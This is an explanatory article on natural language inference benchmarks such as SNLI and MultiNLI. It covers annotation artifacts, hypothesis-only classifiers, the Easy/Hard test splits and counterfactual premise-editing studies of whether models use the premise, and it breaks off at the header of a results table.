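# What accuracy drops on hard test subsets show about how neural models judge entailment

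## Entailment benchmarks and how their test sets are split into easy and hard

Natural language inference (NLI), also known by the older name recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system gives each pair one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis is true if the premise is, *contradiction* means the hypothesis is false if the premise is true, and *neutral* means the premise doesn't settle the question. Researchers have used NLI to test how well neural networks handle the meaning of sentences since 2015, when the first dataset large enough to train them on the task appeared.

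In 2018, three research groups independently found that a simple classifier could guess most of the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset from the hypothesis alone. Two of the groups then split the test items by whether the classifier had guessed correctly. Models given both sentences did much worse on the items the classifier got wrong. Researchers still disagree about what that drop shows about the models, partly because of how the sentences were written and how the items were split.

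### What counts as following

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of one premise used for all three labels. The premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may be true but isn't settled by the premise.

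Entailment benchmarks use a looser standard than logical consequence. Under the usual definition, which NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeats in its instructions to competitors, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader can use background knowledge. In one pair from the 2015 dataset, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport." All five people who judged the pair chose entailment, even though the males might be boys.

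Labeling a pair of sentences as a contradiction requires a convention about whether they describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) discusses two sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe one event but are neutral if they may describe two. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by having both sentences describe the same photograph, so that a reader can normally take "the dog" in one to be the dog in the other.

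### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions from the existing Flickr30k collection. Bowman and colleagues showed each caption, without the photo, to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, so the three labels are almost equally common. About 2,500 workers took part.

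For about a tenth of the pairs, including all 10,000 in the test set, four more people chose a label without knowing the author's. A pair's official, or "gold", label is the one that at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. No label got three votes in 2% of them, and researchers leave those out, which reduces the test set to 9,824 pairs.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs built with nearly the same procedure. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction, and 387 workers again wrote one hypothesis per label. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so MultiNLI has a *matched* test set from those five and a *mismatched* test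 set from the other five. Both corpora were still in use as benchmarks in 2024, when *Lost in Inference* evaluated large language models on them.

Workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, which matters because anyone who writes thousands of false captions will settle into a few ways of making a caption false. The SNLI instructions also suggested some. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," they gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. The first replaces "dogs" with "animals" and "field" with "outdoors" and drops the number. The second adds a purpose. The third puts the dogs into an activity that rules out running.

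The sentences workers wrote for SNLI closely follow the example sentences they were shown. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by running the task with a different example, and "outdoors" is also a natural word for summing up a holiday photo. The example about two dogs cannot fully explain the purpose clauses, since "because" is also typical of neutral hypotheses in MultiNLI, whose workers saw other examples, tailored to each genre.

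### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns that this process leaves in the data *annotation artifacts*. To measure them, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier. They deleted every premise from the training set and broke each hypothesis into its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They then trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that mostly ignores word order, to predict the label from those pieces. Finally, they deleted the premises from the test set too and counted how often the classifier's predictions matched the gold labels.

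The arithmetic is easiest to see in the still simpler classifier of Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*. It is a Naive Bayes model, which picks the label

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; P(y)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid y)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the words of the hypothesis. For each label $y$, the model multiplies how common the label is by how often each word turns up in training hypotheses with that label. The label with the largest product wins. There is no term for the premise, and no term for how the words combine.

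A classifier that sees only the hypothesis does far better than always giving the most frequent label, which is right roughly a third of the time. If the label really depended on the relation between the two sentences, the two methods should do about equally well. Stronger hypothesis-only classifiers do better still. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a recurrent neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019) includes results for RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model.

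| Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3 | – | – |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues; MultiNLI development sets) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa (*Adversarial NLI*) | 71.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

Comparisons with other datasets suggest that this pattern comes from the writing procedure rather than from the use of captions. Tsuchiya ran the same Naive Bayes model on SICK, an older dataset whose sentences also go back to Flickr30k, and it scored 56.7%, the same as always answering "neutral". The main difference is that SICK's builders derived its sentences from existing ones using hand-made rules, whereas people wrote each SNLI hypothesis for a given label. Poliak and colleagues tried ten datasets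 and found the largest relative gains on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two whose hypotheses were written that way.

A hypothesis-only model can also do well when the hypotheses were not written to order. On SPR, a dataset that a program generated from older linguistic annotations, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most frequent label. Some SPR hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient, and no premise is needed to know that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. So a hypothesis-only classifier can succeed through ordinary world knowledge as well as through the habits of annotators. Conversely, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) point out in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of weaknesses in such datasets, that a score near chance does not prove a dataset free of cues.

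### Which cues give the label away

A *cue* is a surface feature that predicts the label in a dataset without settling what follows from the premise. To find the words that act as cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{word}, \textit{class}) = \log \frac{p(\textit{word}, \textit{class})}{p(\textit{word},\cdot)\,p(\cdot,\textit{class})}$$

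The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were independent. A word spread across the labels in the same proportions as the data overall has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. Since each label covers about a third of the data, a word that occurs under only one label has a ratio of about 3, which is the maximum.

Rare words would fill the top of such a list, because a word that occurs only five times may easily appear under a single label by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has a contradiction share of 105 out of 305, or 34%, barely above the one-third share each label starts with. A word that occurs a thousand times, always in contradictions, still has a share of 85%.

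*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports what share of the training hypotheses containing a given word have a given label, which is easier to interpret. The table lists some of the highest values. It is case-sensitive, so "No" means the word at the start of a sentence.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Nobody 99.7%, No 95.8%, cats 93.4%, naked 88.7% | None 85.4%, refused 80.5%, never 79.0% |
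| Neutral | vacation 91.0%, winning 89.9%, favorite 88.7% | addition 69.6%, also 68.6% |
| Entailment | outdoors 78.8%, instrument 74.4%, animal 68.5% | Several 54.7%, various 53.7% |

Negation is the best-known cue for contradiction, since it is the quickest way to make a sentence false. For a premise about a man in a red cap who is painting a bridge, one worker wrote "Nobody wears a cap." The cue is weaker when every kind of negation is counted, not just the most predictive words. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the MultiNLI development pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. Other words that signal contradiction are not negative. Three of the ten that Poliak and colleagues list for SNLI are forms of "sleep", presumably because captions describe people doing things they could not do while asleep. "Cat" is also on the list, presumably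 because Flickr30k has many photos of dogs and workers contradicted their captions by changing the dog to a cat.

A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the premise neither supports nor rules out, and workers mostly added one with a modifier ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or by giving a purpose or cause. In an example from Gururangan and colleagues, the premise describes female athletes huddled together, and the worker's hypothesis adds "because they are working together." Poliak and colleagues report that 83% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "because" are neutral.

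For entailment, workers replaced specific words with more general ones, such as "guitar" with "instrument" and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". These general words are weaker cues than the others, especially in MultiNLI, where "various" signals entailment only 54% of the time.

Hypothesis length is a cue too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by just deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI.

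Any one of these regularities matters less than it may seem. The five strongest contradiction words in SNLI each occur in 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses. In *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, Bowman (2016) checked 100 random test pairs by hand and found one in which the worker had inserted a negation and nine with an inserted modifier or prepositional phrase, eight of them neutral. The 67% must come from many small regularities combined.

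### Dividing the test set

Gururangan and colleagues ran the fastText classifier on each test set and put the items it labelled correctly into an *Easy* subset and the rest into a *Hard* subset. The classifier was 67.0% accurate on SNLI, so about two thirds of the SNLI test items are Easy and a little over 3,200 are Hard. In MultiNLI the two subsets are nearly the same size. Researchers then evaluate full models on these subsets after training them on the ordinary training set, which keeps its premises and all its cues.

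Tsuchiya divided SNLI the same way using Naive Bayes and got 6,219 easy items and 3,605 hard ones. Both subsets contain all three labels in fairly even proportions. The hard subset is 30% entailment, 34% neutral and 35% contradiction, so a model cannot do well or badly on it merely by predicting one label more often than the others.

An item is thus Easy or Hard relative to one classifier, and a better classifier leaves fewer Hard items. An Easy item may have no strong cue, because random guessing alone would put a third of the test set in the Easy subset. A Hard item often has a cue that points to the wrong label. For example, Liu and colleagues give the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", whose gold label is entailment, although 83% of the training hypotheses with "no" are contradictions. (The label is also debatable, because the premise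 has a "bare-chested" man, which ordinarily means a man without a shirt.) The classifier also cannot detect any cue that depends on both sentences, such as how many words they share.

The subsets also differ from paper to paper. The Stanford NLP Group's home page for the dataset, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, offers Gururangan and colleagues' Hard items for download. The gold labels of the MultiNLI test sets are not public. Some later work, including *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), uses a different MultiNLI hard subset, which Mahabadi and colleagues drew from the matched development set in 2020. Liu and colleagues built narrower sets. They count an item as hard only if every strong word pattern in its hypothesis points away from the gold label, and they leave out items with mixed signals.

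Capitalized "Easy" and "Hard" always refer to the split by a hypothesis-only classifier. The same literature uses "hard" in three other ways. Dataset builders who apply adversarial filtering, which Liu and colleagues mention as one remedy for the cues, keep only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. "Hard-to-learn" items, such as the SNLI examples in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023), are training pairs that a model learns late in training or never. A challenge set, of which HANS is the best known for NLI, consists of new test items that researchers write so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

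## The case that the accuracy drop shows reliance on superficial cues

Gururangan and colleagues took the accuracy drop as evidence that NLI models were scoring well by relying on annotation artifacts. On this view, a model learns in training that "nobody" almost always goes with contradiction, and then tends to predict contradiction whenever a hypothesis contains the word. This works on most of the test set, because workers wrote the test sentences under the same instructions and left the same cues in them, but it fails on items where the cue points to the wrong label.

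Researchers call a rule of this kind a *shortcut*. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, follows Geirhos and colleagues in defining a shortcut as a decision rule that works on benchmark data but fails when the data distribution changes.

On this view, cues account for a large part of what looks like inference, but models may still use the premise to some extent. A model that copied the fastText classifier would get every Hard item wrong, but the models of 2018 got more than half of them right.

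### Three models on the Easy and Hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues tested three of the strongest NLI models of the time: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). All three match words in the premise with words in the hypothesis, so their designers clearly meant them to compare the two sentences. The researchers retrained each model with its published code and settings unchanged, on either SNLI or MultiNLI but not both.

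| Test set and model | Full (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Easy-Hard gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 23.0 |
| SNLI, ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| SNLI, DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 20.7 |
| MultiNLI matched, DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 29.5 |
| MultiNLI matched, ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 26.9 |
| MultiNLI matched, DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 |
| MultiNLI mismatched, DAM | 72.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 | 29.5 |
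| MultiNLI mismatched, ESIM | 73.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 | 26.3 |
| MultiNLI mismatched, DIIN | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 | 22.4 |

Every model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the Hard items than on the Easy ones. On SNLI, DAM's error rate was about four times as high on the Hard items (30.6%) as on the Easy ones (7.6%).

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" in the hypothesis. In their conference poster, they put it more bluntly, writing that NLI models "learn from lexical cues rather than entailment semantics." They also point out that most of the models' success came from Easy items, but this is weak evidence, and it is the accuracy gap between the subsets that needs explaining. Because 67% of the SNLI test set is Easy, a model equally accurate on both subsets would get 67% of its correct answers from Easy items. DAM got about 73% of its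 correct answers from them.

The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is smaller for better models. On matched MultiNLI, DIIN beat DAM by 2.3 points on the Easy items and by 8.3 on the Hard ones. The margins differ partly because the Easy scores had less room to rise. Still, the full-set score averages the two and hides where the models differ most, so Hard accuracy is worth reporting separately, as Gururangan and colleagues recommend.

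### The argument in four steps

The argument from these figures to the conclusion runs as follows.

1. *Cues predict labels.* Observed, in the success of hypothesis-only classifiers.
2. *Training rewards whatever predicts labels.* Inferred from how the models learn.
3. *Accuracy falls where the cues fail.* Observed, as long as "where the cues fail" means only "where the hypothesis-only classifier is wrong".
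4. *So the models use the cues.* Inferred, as the best explanation of the rest.

The claim about training rests on the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a single training item it is

$$\ell = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$$

where $y$ is the gold label and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss depends only on that probability. A model that reaches "contradiction" by comparing the sentences and a model that reaches it from the word "nobody" get the same credit if they are equally confident.

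Using a cue can lower the loss even for a model that also uses the premise. Suppose the model compares the two sentences and assigns about equal probability to neutral and contradiction. If the hypothesis contains "nobody", shifting probability to contradiction will improve the model's predictions on average. So training should give the cue some weight unless the comparison is already good enough to make it redundant. How much weight it gets has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the loss function alone.

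These networks can learn the cues. Gururangan and colleagues also trained a version of DAM without the premise, and it did about as well as fastText. The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues is a simplified version of InferSent, a competitive model that normally receives both sentences. But a network that learns the cues from the hypothesis alone may depend on them much less when it also has the premise.

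Gururangan and colleagues support the final step with similar findings for other tasks. Several groups had found that systems for answering questions about images exploit biases in the datasets. Cirik and colleagues found that complex models for locating the object that a phrase describes do well even without the phrase. When Jia and Liang added simple distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages, the accuracy of the top models dropped sharply. The closest parallel comes from Dasgupta and colleagues, who found that InferSent relies on word-level rules to do well on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that supervised models "will exploit shortcuts in the data for gaming the benchmark" if there are any. These findings make reliance on cues a reasonable first guess for DAM, ESIM and DIIN, but they don't measure how much any of the three models depends on cues.

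### Cues in other datasets

Poliak and colleagues showed that datasets other than SNLI and MultiNLI also have this problem. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried. On SPR, the program-generated dataset, it also beat the best published result.

A cue can also be the grammar of a hypothesis rather than a particular word in it. In FN+, another of the six datasets, a program made hypotheses by replacing a word of the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and some of the results are ungrammatical. "That is the way the system works" became "That is the way the system creations", which is labelled as not entailed. Poliak and colleagues checked the grammar of 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model had apparently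 learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment.

Poliak and colleagues argue that interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a dataset that a model can largely solve from one of them is a poor test of inference. They recommend comparing new models with a hypothesis-only baseline instead of one that always predicts the most frequent label. Their results support the claim that cues predict labels, but they didn't test full models on separate subsets, so the results don't show how a model given both sentences makes its predictions.

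### Items whose word patterns oppose the label

Only some Hard items have a cue that points to the wrong label, and only those directly test whether models follow cues. For *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues used explicit word patterns to isolate such items in narrower sets.

A pattern consists of up to three words, possibly with gaps between them. For example, one pattern is "A" followed by any two words, "outdoors" and a full stop, and 95.9% of the SNLI training hypotheses that contain it are entailments. Liu and colleagues kept a pattern if it occurred in at least 50 training items and if more than 80% of those items had the same label (70% for MultiNLI). They then collected the test items in which every pattern agrees with the gold label and the items in which every pattern conflicts with it.

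The paper gives the sizes of the "easy and hard" SNLI sets as 327 and 1,760, but those numbers must be in the wrong order. Each pattern goes with one label more than 80% of the time, so a large majority of test items should agree with their patterns. If the easy set has 1,760 items, 84% of the items in the two sets agree, about as expected. For mismatched MultiNLI, the paper gives 371 and 1,085, and a follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), lists the hard set at about 370 items, so the smaller set is the hard one there too.

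Liu and colleagues tested six models, including three pretrained ones (BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa). The table gives the results after training on SNLI. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the remaining 7,737 test items, which have either no patterns or conflicting ones, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Patterns agree with label (1,760 items) | No patterns or conflicting ones (7,737, calculated) | Patterns oppose label (327 items) | Hard subset of Gururangan and colleagues |
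|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 97.2 | 82.7 | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| DAM | 97.8 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| ESIM | 97.7 | 86.1 | 68.2 | 75.2 |
| BERT | 98.2 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| XLNet | 98.0 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa | 98.9 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 82.7 |

We would expect this if the models follow cues. Accuracy is higher than in the middle column where the patterns agree with the label, and lower where they oppose it. It is also lower on the opposing items than on the Hard subset, where only some of the items have a misleading cue. But the results would look similar if sentences that go against a strong pattern tend to be odd or mislabelled, as with the "no chest hair" hypothesis about a bare-chested man.

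Changing the training data gives a more direct test. Liu and colleagues deleted every SNLI training item that contained a pattern with a share above 70%, balanced the labels, and retrained InferSent, DAM and ESIM on the remaining 44% of the data. They also trained the same models on random samples of the same size and label balance. InferSent's accuracy on the agreeing test items was 86.4% after training on the filtered data, compared with 96.9% after training on a random sample. Its accuracy on the opposing items was 61.5%, compared with 56.0%. Accuracy changed in the same directions for DAM and ESIM, and for all three models on MultiNLI.

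The models did worse on agreeing items but better on opposing ones, which is good evidence that the patterns had been leading them to wrong answers. If they had simply seen too few examples of "nobody" in training to learn what the word does to a sentence, they should have done worse on both. The effect is modest, though. For InferSent, 5.5 points on 327 items is about 18 items, and a 25-point gap between agreeing and opposing items remained.

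The evidence that pretrained models rely on superficial cues is weaker. In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with reweighted items. The more probability a hypothesis-only model assigned to an item's correct label, the less weight they gave that item. BERT's accuracy on the 371 opposing items rose from 73.9% to 74.7%, a difference of three items. Either the reweighting did little to stop BERT from using the cues, or most of its errors on those items had some other cause.

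### Recent versions of the argument

Researchers still make this argument about newer models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that BERT relies mainly on surface patterns and statistical cues in NLI. It bases this on experiments by Talman and colleagues, who trained BERT on corrupted data containing meaningless sentences and then tested it on meaningful pairs.

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa model on samples from the 2018 split of SNLI. It scored 98.9% on 276 Easy items and 83.1% on 285 Hard items. They read the drop as a sign that the model might be relying on surface features of the hypothesis. They add that comparing the two subsets doesn't fully settle whether it does, since a model may use an informative premise even where the hypothesis alone would be enough to predict the label.

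Ignatev and colleagues therefore replaced every premise with "Something is happening" and scored the answers against the original labels. RoBERTa got 51.4% of the Easy items right and 28.1% of the Hard ones, so the model tends to follow the cues when the premise is useless. But its accuracy on the Easy items fell by nearly half, so many of its original answers there had depended on the premise. Ignatev and colleagues treat the 23-point difference as a measure of how often the model predicts from the hypothesis alone. That goes too far, because a model that falls back on cues when the premise is useless may give them little weight when it has a useful one.

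*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) makes a stronger claim. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained language model, on SNLI twice, once with both sentences and once with hypotheses alone. It reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with hypotheses alone. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between chance (33.3%) and 61.6% "likely relies on spurious correlations rather than true NLI reasoning," which would attribute about 28 points of a full model's accuracy to cues.

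The 61.6% doesn't show that a model given the premise relies on the same cues as a hypothesis-only model. It is the share of items that a model *can* label correctly without the premise, and a model that has the premise may reach the same labels in another way. In one of the *HypoNLI* examples, the premise is "Two cats playing on the bed together" and the hypothesis is "The dogs are playing on the bed." A hypothesis-only model can get this right because 83% of the training hypotheses that end in "bed" are contradictions. A full model can get it right because cats are not dogs. Both answers count equally toward the accuracy score. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* more carefully concludes that a successful test of this kind indicates that "the benchmark, not the model, deserves scrutiny."

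Counting how often a full model agrees with a hypothesis-only model has the same problem, because even a model that made no mistakes would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) found that ELECTRA-small gave the same answer as a hypothesis-only model on 49.85% of SNLI items, and treats this figure as a measure of reliance on bias. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. A perfect model's agreement rate would equal whichever figure is correct, and ELECTRA-small's rate lies between the two.

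Román Jaimes also ran a better test, and its results count against the 28-point claim. The test starts from 468 SNLI validation items whose hypotheses contain strong two-word cues, such as "nobody is". GPT-5 mini, a large language model, made small changes to each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, the new premise puts two boys on a trampoline inside. A hypothesis-only model must give both versions the same answer, so it can't get both right.

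When given both the premise and the hypothesis, ELECTRA-small got both versions right in 63.5% of the pairs. Its accuracy over all the items was 81.6%, so it must have got exactly one version right in nearly all of the other pairs. It could have done so by following the cue regardless of the premise, or by misjudging one of the premises. So even among hypotheses chosen for their strong cues, this kind of cue-following can explain the model's answers in at most 36.5% of the pairs.

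Román Jaimes then trained the model further on about 29,000 items from pairs of this kind. The share of pairs for which it judged both versions correctly rose to 81.0%, which suggests that cues had caused some of the earlier errors. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell by about 5 points, from 89.4% to 84.1%. If 28 points had depended on cues, the loss would probably have been larger, although the new training items balanced only the strongest cues and the model could still have used weaker ones.

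## The case that models use the premise despite the cues

Román Jaimes's test with paired premises relies on a distinction between what a model can do without the premise and what it does when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that earlier researchers had not clearly separated the two. A hypothesis-only classifier shows that a full model could ignore the premise and still get many labels right, but not that it does ignore it. Rudinger also co-authored the 2018 paper by Poliak and colleagues.

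Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. Someone who never sees the relevant part of the examples has to learn the giveaways, but someone who sees the whole of each example may still learn to do the task properly. So the first person's score is weak evidence of how the second person does the task.

RoBERTa-base reached 91% accuracy when fine-tuned on SNLI with the premises and 70% when fine-tuned without them. The model with premises was also generally more confident in the correct label. But on ordinary test items the cue and the premise usually point to the same label, so these results don't show which one the model follows when they conflict.

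### Rewriting the premise by hand

To create such conflicts, Srikanth and Rudinger started from SNLI test items that at least one of two cue-based models had labelled correctly. The models were the hypothesis-only RoBERTa and a bag-of-words model (fastText, trained on the words and short phrases of both sentences). One author then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged.

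In one item, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, the girl "sits on an ox carrying her through the middle of the Sahara", which changes the correct label to entailment. As with Román Jaimes's pairs, a model can get both versions right only by using the premise. Here it also helps to know that the Sahara is a desert.

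There are six ways to change one of the three labels into another, and the authors edited 50 items for each. The table gives the accuracy of the full RoBERTa model on the 300 edited items.

| Correct label before the edit | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Srikanth and Rudinger summarise the results as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy", which is wrong for one of the six label changes, neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 items right. Its accuracy over all 300 items was 73%. These are the best figures from five training runs, so a typical run was probably somewhat worse.

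The other 300 edited items come from δ-SNLI, a dataset about evidence that strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the sentence "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that he is eating. Crowd workers wrote these extra sentences on request, so they contain cues too, and a model given only these sentences is 65% accurate. Srikanth and Rudinger kept the extra sentence and rewrote the conclusion so that the label flipped. RoBERTa was right on 76% of the items that changed from weakening to strengthening and on 75% of those that changed the other way.

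The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the edited δ-SNLI items, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. So the editing had not simply introduced words that give away the new label. Selection partly explains the low scores, though, since many items were included because this model had labeled the originals correctly.

The second author labelled the edited items without seeing either the old label or the intended one. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

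$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The intended SNLI labels are equally common, so $p_e$ is one third. A kappa of 0.78 then means the second author chose the intended label about 85% of the time, so 85% is a better reference point than 100% for RoBERTa's 73%.

The neutral-to-entailment result is the best evidence in the experiment for reliance on cues. RoBERTa kept assigning much of its probability to neutral, as a model would if it were following cues in the hypothesis. It predicted entailment for 45 of the 50 items that had been contradictions, so it had no general bias against that label. But the neutral-to-entailment edits may also require harder inferences. A neutral hypothesis usually adds a detail, such as a purpose, and it is difficult to write a premise that guarantees the detail without repeating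 it.

Srikanth and Rudinger's title is thus stronger than their results. The figures support the conclusion they give in the paper, that models use the context to overcome the cues "in many, but not all, cases".

### Premises revised by crowd workers

An earlier experiment of the same kind had a less favourable result. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers revise SNLI premises so that each hypothesis got two new ones, one for each label it didn't originally have. Other workers checked the revisions. BERT, fine-tuned on the full SNLI training set, scored 90.4% on the original test pairs but 54.3% on the 800 pairs with revised premises.

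A hypothesis-only model scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the revised ones. The second figure follows almost directly from the first. If the model was right about the original pair, it must be wrong about both revised pairs, because it gives the same answer every time. If it was wrong about the original, it must be right about exactly one of the two. Its expected accuracy is therefore half of its original error rate:

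$$\frac{100 - 69.0}{2} = 15.5\%$$

No hypothesis-only model can score more than 50% on the revised pairs, even if it gets every original pair wrong. BERT scored 54.3%, above that limit and far above 15.4%, so it must have used the premises. It still got almost half of the revised pairs wrong.

Adding ordinary SNLI training data had opposite effects on the two models. When Kaushik and colleagues increased the training set from 8,300 pairs to about 500,000, the hypothesis-only model's accuracy on revised premises fell from 20.5% to 15.4%, because it had learned the cues better, while BERT's rose from 44.6% to 54.3%. The additional data contained the same kinds of cues, so BERT must also have learned something else from it.

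It isn't clear why BERT did so much worse here than RoBERTa did on Srikanth and Rudinger's items. RoBERTa is the stronger model, but the edits also differ, and some of the crowd workers' premises are strange. One makes "A tall person on a bike" an entailment by putting the rider in a competition "for people above 7 ft". Another has a man standing on a river bank "with only a camera", which is supposed to contradict "He is fishing."

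### Replacing the premise with a random one

Rewriting premises by hand is slow, and Srikanth and Rudinger tested only one full model on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT), which needs no editing.

CAT replaces the premise with one from another item, chosen at random. The hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around", for instance, might get the premise "The dog barked." The two sentences now have nothing to do with each other, so the label should be neutral. The test uses only the items that the model originally labelled as entailment or contradiction, because an answer of neutral would have no reason to change. The score is the share of answers that do change:

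$$A = \frac{1}{5\,|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\big[M(p'_{ij}, h_i) \neq M(p_i, h_i)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of items with a non-neutral answer, $M$ is the model, $p_i$ and $h_i$ are the original premise and hypothesis, and $p'_{ij}$ is one of five random replacements for the premise. The bracket equals 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise.

Elazar and colleagues considered deleting the premise instead, but a model that has always seen two sentences may behave oddly when it gets one, so its answer might reflect the unfamiliar input rather than a habit of ignoring the premise. Ignatev and colleagues' experiment, which used "Something is happening" as every premise, raises a similar worry.

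They fine-tuned twelve models on three NLI datasets: MultiNLI, RTE (an older dataset with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment) and WANLI (a three-label dataset from 2022 that crowd workers and a language model produced together). The table shows five of the models. A dash means the model's ordinary accuracy on the dataset was no better than chance.

| Answers that changed (%) | RTE | WANLI | MultiNLI | Ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI (%) |
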